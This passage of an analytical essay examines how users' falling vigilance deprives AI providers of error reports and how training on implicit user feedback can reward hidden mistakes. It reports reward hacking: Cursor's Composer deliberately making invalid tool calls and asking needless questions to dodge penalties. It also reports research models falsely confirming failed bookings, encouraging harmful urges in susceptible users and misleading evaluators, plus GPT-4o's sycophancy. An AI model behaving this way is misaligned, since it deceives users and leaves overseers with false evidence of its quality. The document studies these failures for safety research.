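The system now makes a quarter as many errors, but users miss as many as before. The errors they miss are also more serious. At the start, users check every answer that could waste more than five minutes of their time if it were wrong, so they never lose more than that to a missed error. By the end, they can lose up to 20 minutes.

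The users are still better off. The time they spend on checks plus the trouble from missed errors falls from about 440 minutes to 250, so they were right to stop checking. But the provider could have heard about up to 75 errors at the start, and by the end it can't hear about any.

The number of missed errors stays at exactly 25 because the example spreads the stakes evenly. With a different spread, it could rise or fall. Once nobody checks, further improvement in the AI's accuracy reduces the number of missed errors. The noticing rate can't rise under these assumptions, because a sensible user never has a reason to check more when the error rate falls. Complacency, or the tendency to overlook rare errors, would lower the noticing rate further.

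### Losing the ability to spot errors

Users who never check AI answers still notice some errors because they know the subject. They could notice fewer if using AI gradually made them lose the knowledge or practice they need to recognise a mistake.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

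The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But on new items they judged alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from mistaking fake news for real news.

If participants had suffered a lasting loss of skill, they should also have done worse at the start of a session, before they used the chatbot that day. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in the last session, but a decline that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot caused at least part of the larger decline. They describe no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom with the task could also have contributed.

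Participants also never had to catch the chatbot in an error. Before the study, the researchers tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so it had been right about every item participants would see. The study measured their ability to recognise fake news, which may differ from their ability to recognise a chatbot's mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study that measured a skill closer to the one oversight requires. Three months after clinicians began to use AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. A clinician who is worse at finding tumours herself is also less likely to notice when the AI misses one.

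Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking habits lower. AI use may weaken those habits, or people who have them may use AI less. Bengio and colleagues describe the research on lost skills as early-stage and say that long-term evidence is lacking.

If the loss of skill is real, it would be harder to reverse than a lapse of attention. A failed test or a warning can make someone look again, but a clinician who is out of practice could look again and still miss a tumour. She would then have no error to report to the company that made the AI.

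## When supervision changes form

People who stop checking an AI in one way may start checking it in another. A treasurer who asks an agent to write a program for members' refunds could approve each command before the agent runs it, which is *step supervision*. He could let the agent work and stop it if he sees it giving a full refund to someone who left halfway through the year, which is *intervention*. Or he could wait until the agent finishes, then test the program on three members whose refunds he has worked out by hand, which is *outcome supervision*. This last form may suit him best, because he knows what the refunds should be even if he can't read code.

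The company behind the agent can record a rejected command, or an interruption and whatever he types to explain it. But if he finds a wrong refund while running the program at home, the company learns of it only if he goes back to the agent or sends a report. So he could get better at catching errors while the company hears about fewer of them.

Programmers combine several ways of supervising AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, who could choose more than one answer. Of these, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52% check the finished result and 31% review changes step by step. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

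Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that the developers rarely watched agents work. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed the result, often treating passed tests as proof that the code was right. Anyone relying on tests this way would have missed every hidden fault in Dissanayake's programming experiment, because the faulty code passed the tests.

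### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the main evidence that trusting users keep supervising. It analyzes interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, sorted by how many sessions each person had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

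More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

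If that is right, the argument's second premise is too simple, because people can check fewer steps and still object more often. But interruptions could also rise without users catching any more mistakes. Suppose a new user catches ten mistakes in 100 turns, five by refusing permission and five by interrupting. Later she lets most actions through automatically, and in another 100 turns she catches one mistake by refusing permission and nine by interrupting. She now interrupts in 9% of turns instead of 5%, but she still catches ten mistakes. If she stopped refusing permission altogether, she would catch only nine.

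Turns also differ in length. A later Anthropic report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that a prompt leads to about five actions when the user is a novice at the task and 12 when the user is an expert. People with many sessions aren't necessarily experts, but if their turns were longer by the same ratio, they would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with once for people with few sessions.

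Many interruptions aren't corrections. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, it found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, they already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct Claude or add context mid-turn in about 3% of turns. Anthropic says experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

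### Users who changed and users who stayed

The rise in automatic approval could come from cautious users leaving rather than from growing trust. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 give up on the tool and everyone else stays, the share who use automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, though nobody has changed their habits.

The people at the far end of Anthropic's chart are unusual. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by comparing the early and late sessions of only the people who reached 750.

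An independent set of sessions gives some support to the idea that people who delegate more still object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code the developer saved to the project) rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Yet the interruption rate in the Claude Code sessions stayed stable over time. Developers also pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it.

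That is far more than the 7% of turns that Nam's team classified as negative at Google, though the two studies define an objection differently. Programmers evidently still correct agents often, but they can also miss a lot of problems. Baumann and colleagues used an automated scan to look for security weaknesses in the committed code. They found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written practically all the code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. Developers may have used agents for different kinds of projects, which could explain some of the gap.

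### Fewer interventions, better results

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

The success rate is for the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and it may have taken a lack of complaints as a sign of success. If so, staff who became less critical would have raised the measured success rate without any improvement in the code. A doubling is probably too large for this to explain fully, but an independent check of the finished code would be better evidence.

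The expertise report, which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, provides further evidence about who corrects an agent when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed work, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

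Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone who got a session back on track with good corrections was therefore more likely to count as an expert, so the link between expertise and recovery is partly circular. Novices still chose what Hirschman calls exit more often than everyone else, so the provider gets the least explanation from the people who most need help.

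### What step approval was worth

If people hardly read the requests they approve, little oversight is lost when they are no longer asked to approve them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely or disagree with them more often.

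Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code and approved Claude's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the decline within sessions matches the experience of a third of the practitioners, who told Salerno and colleagues they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

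Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The February figures therefore reflect an older default. Many new users will never go through a period of approving every step, and a rise in automatic approval since August is weak evidence of how much they trust Claude.

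### One wrong word

In 2025, an AI model reorganising code for the company behind sketch.dev changed "break" to "continue" while moving a block from one file to another, as Schneier (2025) recounts in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*. "Break" tells a program to leave a loop, while "continue" tells it to go round again. A loop that should have recorded an error and stopped now ran forever, and the system crashed. flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes the team's explanation that they missed the edit in code review because it was small and sat inside a much larger move.

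Another programmer might accept the same change. If the agent runs a test and the program hangs, the agent may correct the change at once, and the agent's maker has a record of the failure. If the test runs overnight on the programmer's own server, she may undo the change by hand in the morning. A colleague who spots the error will probably comment in the company's review system. A customer whose screen freezes will complain to the company that sold him the software, which may not tell him that an AI wrote the code.

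Somebody corrects the error in all these cases, but the AI provider may learn of it only in the first, unless someone asks the agent to fix it. The sketch.dev team described its failure publicly, so the provider could have read about it, but few companies publish an account of every bug.

Studies of chat logs have the same gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. Only 9% ended in a visible resolution, and nine in ten of those needed an explicit correction from the developer. In the other 91%, the developer may have repaired the code herself, lived with the problem or given up. The count excludes cases in which developers rejected the agent's work or edited it by hand without comment.

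Repairs often go back through the agent, at least in open-source projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 agent-proposed changes that projects had accepted. Later changes verifiably fixed 4.5% of them within 30 days. The same agent submitted 69.6% of these fixes, people submitted 27.4%, and other agents submitted the rest. The agent's provider may therefore have a record of most of the repairs, although each one might look like an ordinary new task. To link fixes to the original mistakes, the researchers had to compare the files both had changed, then have people and an AI model examine the likely pairs.

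People appear to do much more of the work by another measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which human developers did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. Maintenance includes new features as well as fixes, so both results can be right.

The colleague in the example may also not look at the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted changes by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. When agents submit changes themselves, other AI tools do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agents' changes that received any review, 58% were reviewed only by AI and 8% only by people. These figures understate human attention because some people read a change without commenting, but a provider can't learn from a reading that leaves no record.

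### Answers that nobody can run

Programmers are unusually well placed to supervise AI by checking its results. They can run code within seconds, compare it with the old version and write tests that keep checking it when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic cautions that its findings may not apply to law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyzed posts about OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and found that people who described its work as useful had either decided beforehand where to keep control or reviewed the outcome afterwards. One user let it handle outgoing messages on the condition that a human approve each one before it was sent. This can work because someone who reads a draft message can usually tell whether she wants to send it.

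The reader of a search summary has no steps to approve and no chance to interrupt, so she can only judge the finished summary. Often nothing shows her that it is wrong, as with the invented letter from the medieval battle. Her later experience can even mislead her. If a summary recommends a useless cream for a rash, the rash may clear up anyway, and she may recommend the cream to her sister.

Some errors in code also go unnoticed in use. A program with a security weakness can run perfectly for years, so a programmer who only tries it out may never find the weakness.

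Someone other than the user may still catch a mistake in an AI's health advice. When a parent repeats the doubled painkiller dose at the pharmacy counter, the pharmacist can correct it. The child is safe, but unless the parent or pharmacist reports the mistake, the AI may give the same answer to the next parent who asks.

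## When silence is counted as approval in training

If nobody reports the doubled painkiller dose, an AI company that trains its models on how users behave may count the conversation as a success and make the models more likely to give the same answer again.

*Implicit-feedback training* changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using rewards computed from what users do after the model answers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described its method in some detail.

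### A new version every five hours

Cursor first used the method for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore teaches the model to suggest nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower than that.

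The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

With Tab, a programmer who ignores a suggestion counts against it. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger changes, and one sign of success is that its edits are still there later. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the training cycle in March 2026:

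1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond to its work.
2. It collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from these interactions and turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse.
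5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps because the rewards then apply to the model being trained rather than an older version. The rewards are still noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Growing trust in AI can't easily explain these differences, because an A/B test compares people who use the two versions over the same period. But the first two figures would also improve if the new version's mistakes were harder to spot, because a programmer who doesn't notice a bug keeps the edit and doesn't complain. Faster responses may also have put people in a better mood. Cursor gives no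 margins of error and doesn't report how many of the edits that stayed were correct.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward, so outsiders can't tell how much a surviving edit or a missing complaint counts. User behaviour is also only one source of rewards, and those from simulated coding sessions don't weaken when users stop paying attention. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for that model takes place in such sessions, where the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered.

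#### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Training on user behaviour twice taught Composer to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which have to follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures were not penalized. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

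In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and code it didn't write couldn't earn a penalty. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worse to ask than to edit. Without a fix, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

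### What a missing objection teaches

The simplest rule that counts silence as approval gives an answer a reward of 1 unless the user objects, and 0 if she does. A correct answer then earns 1 − f on average, where f is the false objection rate, and a wrong one earns 1 − q, where q is the objection rate. The difference between the two is:

(1 − f) − (1 − q) = q − f

This difference is all that the rule can teach a model about being right. Suppose that f is 2%:

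| Wrong answers that draw an objection (q) | A correct answer earns | A wrong answer earns | Difference | Answers of each kind needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 12 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 298 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1,180 |

The last column allows for chance. With n correct and n wrong answers, the standard error of the difference in average reward is the square root of [q(1 − q) + f(1 − f)] / n. If we ask for a difference of at least twice the standard error, we need

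n = 4 × [q(1 − q) + f(1 − f)] / (q − f)²

answers of each kind. When q falls from 30% to 5%, the difference shrinks to about a ninth of its size, but the number of answers needed grows about 25 times, mostly because the difference is squared.

This is manageable for a large provider when the mistake is common. Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day, so a few hundred examples of a frequent error would arrive almost at once. But if a chatbot gets one small town's tenancy rule wrong and 50 people a year ask about it, the wait grows from a few months to several years.

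More data doesn't help once users object to wrong answers less often than to correct ones (q < f), because wrong answers then get a higher average reward. This probably won't happen across all of a product's answers, but it easily could for some questions. Suppose someone asks whether her restaurant plan is sound, and it isn't. If 10% of people in her position would object to hearing that, and only 1% would object to false encouragement, the encouragement gets an average reward of 0.99 and the truth gets 0.90. The provider's overall figures could still look healthy, because the correct answer to most questions isn't unwelcome in this way.

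#### Slower learning, or learning the wrong thing

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what unreliable rewards do over a whole training run. They assumed a checker that rewards some wrong answers and fails to reward some correct ones. The direction of training then depends on a number J, the share of correct answers that earn a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. Under the silence rule, J is q − f. If p is the share of a model's answers to some prompt that are wrong, then:

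rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers increase until they replace the right ones. The researchers checked this by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

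This result is partly reassuring. As long as users object to wrong answers more often than to correct ones, the model should end up equally accurate and just take longer to get there. If 10% of answers are wrong, the fall in q from 30% to 5% slows the process by a factor of about 6.5. (The factor isn't 9 because σ shrinks too.)

However, the equation gives every wrong answer to a prompt the same chance of a reward. Users notice some errors much more easily than others. An error that nobody can notice earns a reward every time, so its effect doesn't average out as random mistakes by the checker do.

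Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors of this kind with automatic tests in place of users. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, rewarding it for passing the tasks' original tests, of which there were about three each. A second copy trained on the same tasks but had to pass a different set of about a hundred tests per task. The short tests accept the same wrong programs each time they appear. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and about 48% of these had real bugs. (The rest failed because of problems with the tests.)

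Yet this did little harm. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the short tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks, and a larger gap than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. Wrongly rewarded programs were about as common at the end as at the beginning, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to produce more of them. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. He cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false approvals made performance stall or collapse.

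### Hiding an error pays as well as fixing it

Training on silence has another weakness, which remains even when users object to every kind of error more often than to correct answers. With an error rate of e, the average reward is 1 − (1 − e)f − eq. A model can raise it by making fewer errors, but also by making errors that fewer people notice:

| | Error rate | Errors that draw an objection | Average reward |
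|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 30% | 0.952 |
| Half as many errors | 5% | 30% | 0.966 |
| Errors half as noticeable | 10% | 15% | 0.967 |

Hiding half the errors earns the model slightly more reward than removing half of them, because users sometimes object to correct answers too. Training will favour whichever change is easier for the model to make. When a question is beyond the model's ability, the model can't earn more reward by being right, but it might by sounding more confident. If users complain more about "I don't know" than about a confident guess, training will also discourage the honest reply.

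A model can learn to deceive people without intending to, since training reinforces whatever earned a reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves mathematically that this can happen when the people judging an AI see only part of what it did. In one of its examples, an AI that manages someone's assets reports that they are growing when they aren't.

#### Bookings that never happened

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

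In one scenario, a simulated user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. These users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them about the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another scenario, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urges. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their urges, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change.

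The researchers also tried using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking, which the researchers considered harder to detect.

The researchers simulated these users and instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The users also gave explicit ratings, but a rule that counted silence as approval would have the same problem with the bookings, because a user can't object to an error message she never sees.

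#### A disputed experiment with people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a *reward model* to imitate people's judgements, then trains the main model to score well with it. The study applied RLHF to questions about long stories, using two different reward models, and to programming problems, using two simple tests in place of human judgement.

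Training barely improved correctness, but it raised evaluators' approval of the output by 6 to 14 percentage points. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of the programs, up from 29.6%. With one of the reward models for the stories, their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The wrong programs were harder to read after training and often passed the evaluators' own tests.

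The evidence from the stories has since come into doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had co-led the study with simulated users, examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the code cut the stories so short during training that at least 86% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward models didn't see the stories at all.

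Chandna's team repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, giving the full text to both that model and the reward model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model and the shortened stories, the reward hacking also disappeared, but accuracy stayed close to chance. The team did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a similar problem with shortened text. However, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique, the team wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this problem explained most of the effect there.

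Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models, because people with little time can't check long texts either. Their critics answer that the published paper doesn't mention this choice. Both results make sense in terms of q − f. A judge who has never seen the story can hardly object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, so training mostly rewards a persuasive manner. Training rewards correct answers when the judge has the story and can tell right from wrong.

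Some chatbot users, like the judge without the story, have to assess answers about a text they haven't read. Someone who asks for a summary of a 60-page report because she doesn't want to read it will find it hard to object to a false sentence in the summary. Chandna's team accepts that training a model on users' feedback gives it an incentive to mislead those users.

### Hearts, replies and return visits

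A provider can instead count silence against a response, as Meta tried with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can add a heart to a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. They labeled responses with a heart as 1 and all others as 0. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with different weights on hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them:

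| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| High | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million responses. The helpfulness score is an estimate from a reward model trained on expert judgements, but a 16% drop is a lot to lose for so few extra hearts.

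The chatbot's responses had become more cheerful and ended more conversations, because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell in reply to each message. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, so training with it could give the chatbot a tone that people liked without making it much more accurate.

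A provider could instead reward any response that gets a reply, but this would also reward responses that users correct. Pang and colleagues tried this reward with BlenderBot, using it to pick the best of 20 possible responses rather than to change the chatbot's weights. The share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, perhaps because people answer when someone provokes them. When the researchers instead rewarded responses that got joyful replies of at least five words, the share of controversial responses fell to 8.5%.

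Several signals together can work better than one. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as agreement, complaints, new insights and return visits, and used simulated conversations to compare ways of combining these signals.

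Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the increase in users' predicted chance of returning that rewarding a combination of 26 signals did. But when the researchers rewarded users' approval this way, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. A company that counted expressions of distress would have seen an improvement, whereas Zhu and colleagues interpret the change as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

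Combining 26 signals increased appreciation and positive feelings and left distress about the same. In a live A/B test, a model trained on the combined signals also brought more users back. Slingshot has a commercial interest in that result, though the researchers point to evidence that people who use Ash more see a greater reduction in depression symptoms. But all the signals come from user behavior, and none directly measures whether Ash's advice was right.

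### GPT-4o: misled by users, then warned by them

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how training on explicit approval can contribute to sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

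The model generally did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, but none of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and a favourable A/B test, and it released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

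Thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures used in the A/B test, so the test wasn't an independent check. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI hasn't explained why users seemed happy in the test but helped reveal the problem within days of the rollout. Scale may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. If one in a thousand had been disturbed enough to complain, that would have been half a million people, but the same proportion would hardly have changed the average in a small test. People can also describe a problem in words, while a thumbs-up rate only shows how many were pleased.

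Flattery is also easier to recognise than most errors. People could see that the model was praising bad ideas, and they could share examples. If the update had made the model more likely to invent letters from medieval commanders, users might have approved of it just as much in the test, and few would have noticed the problem after the release.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with flattery, which people may tire of, and with mistakes they discover later. It does nothing about false beliefs that never cause users any trouble they can trace to the chatbot.

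A more accurate model of what users like wouldn't solve the problem either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to people's preferences, not to mistakes in modelling them, and proposes correcting the reward by penalising agreement. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A similar penalty for factual errors would require a way to detect the errors that users miss.

### When real users are harder to fool

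Cursor acknowledges that training on real users carries a greater risk of reward hacking, but argues that a model will find it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report.

One of Zhu's simulations supports the first half of this claim. A training method achieved a high predicted rate of return visits even though the chatbot had begun to repeat a meaningless filler token, which would surely have made real users leave. The researchers discovered the repetition by reading the conversations.

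Cursor's argument holds only if the user discovers the failure before the company computes the reward, and responds in a way that lowers it. This is likely when an agent's program crashes the first time she runs it. Cursor says it currently gets feedback within an hour of most edits. If the program fails only in an overnight test, she may undo the edit after Cursor has counted it as kept. If the program contains a security weakness that nobody finds, the edit may stay for years and look like a complete success.

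Neither of Composer's two exploits depended on fooling anyone. A programmer could see that the agent had failed after a broken tool call, but Cursor discarded that example. She could also see that the agent had asked a needless question, but asking it didn't lower the model's reward. Jackson's team writes that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In both cases, a higher reward didn't mean a better model. The team credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with uncovering the needless questions.

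Unlike a hidden test in a simulation, which stays equally strict, users may also check less as they get used to good results. The reward for a bad edit then rises, even though neither the model nor the reward formula has changed.

Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. It would then get feedback less often, but the feedback would be clearer because users would judge a complete result. By the formula above, this could be a net benefit. If users objected to 15% of failures instead of 5%, and f stayed at 2%, Cursor would need about 35 examples of each kind instead of 298, or about an eighth as much feedback. But if users only glance at the work because it looks finished, they will object to fewer failures, and Cursor will have less feedback about them.

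## Whether users know something automated judges do not

Losing users' corrections would matter little to a company if an AI model could find the same mistakes. Companies already use *automated judges*, AI models that grade an answer or compare two answers. These judges can evaluate millions of answers that no user rated. Researchers disagree about how much users' comments add.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi of New York University found that users' comments are a noisy source to learn from. Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend replied in September 2026, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, that the comments are useful but automated judges fail to recognise their usefulness.

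### The case against the comments

Liu's team looked for feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, where people mostly came to compare chatbots. They counted praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying what would be right, and asking for something missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label the rest.

GPT-4o-mini was bad at detecting feedback. On whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. When it also had to tell praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it called complaints had been labeled as complaints by humans. The team's experiments relied on GPT-4o-mini's labels, so many of the "complaints" in them may have been new requests.

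With that caution, the labels hint at what prompts feedback. Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' responses, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints. In LMSYS, complaints tended to follow vaguer requests, but in WildChat they didn't. Requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026) describes WildChat users complaining about correct refusals.

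Liu's team then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer that had apparently drawn a complaint. It wrote one version from the original request alone and another that also used the old answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, serving as the judge, scored both. It preferred the version based on the complaint in 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases when it could read the complaint, and in 19% and 9% when it couldn't.

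The lower figures are easy to explain, since a judge that isn't told the user wanted labels on a chart has no basis for rewarding them. The near-tie is more surprising, but the comparison was flawed. When GPT-4o-mini used the complaint, it was also given a weaker chatbot's answer, and it may have patched that answer instead of writing a better one. If the "complaint" was actually a new question, using it would also have made the rewrite worse.

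Finally, the team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the results. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
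|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

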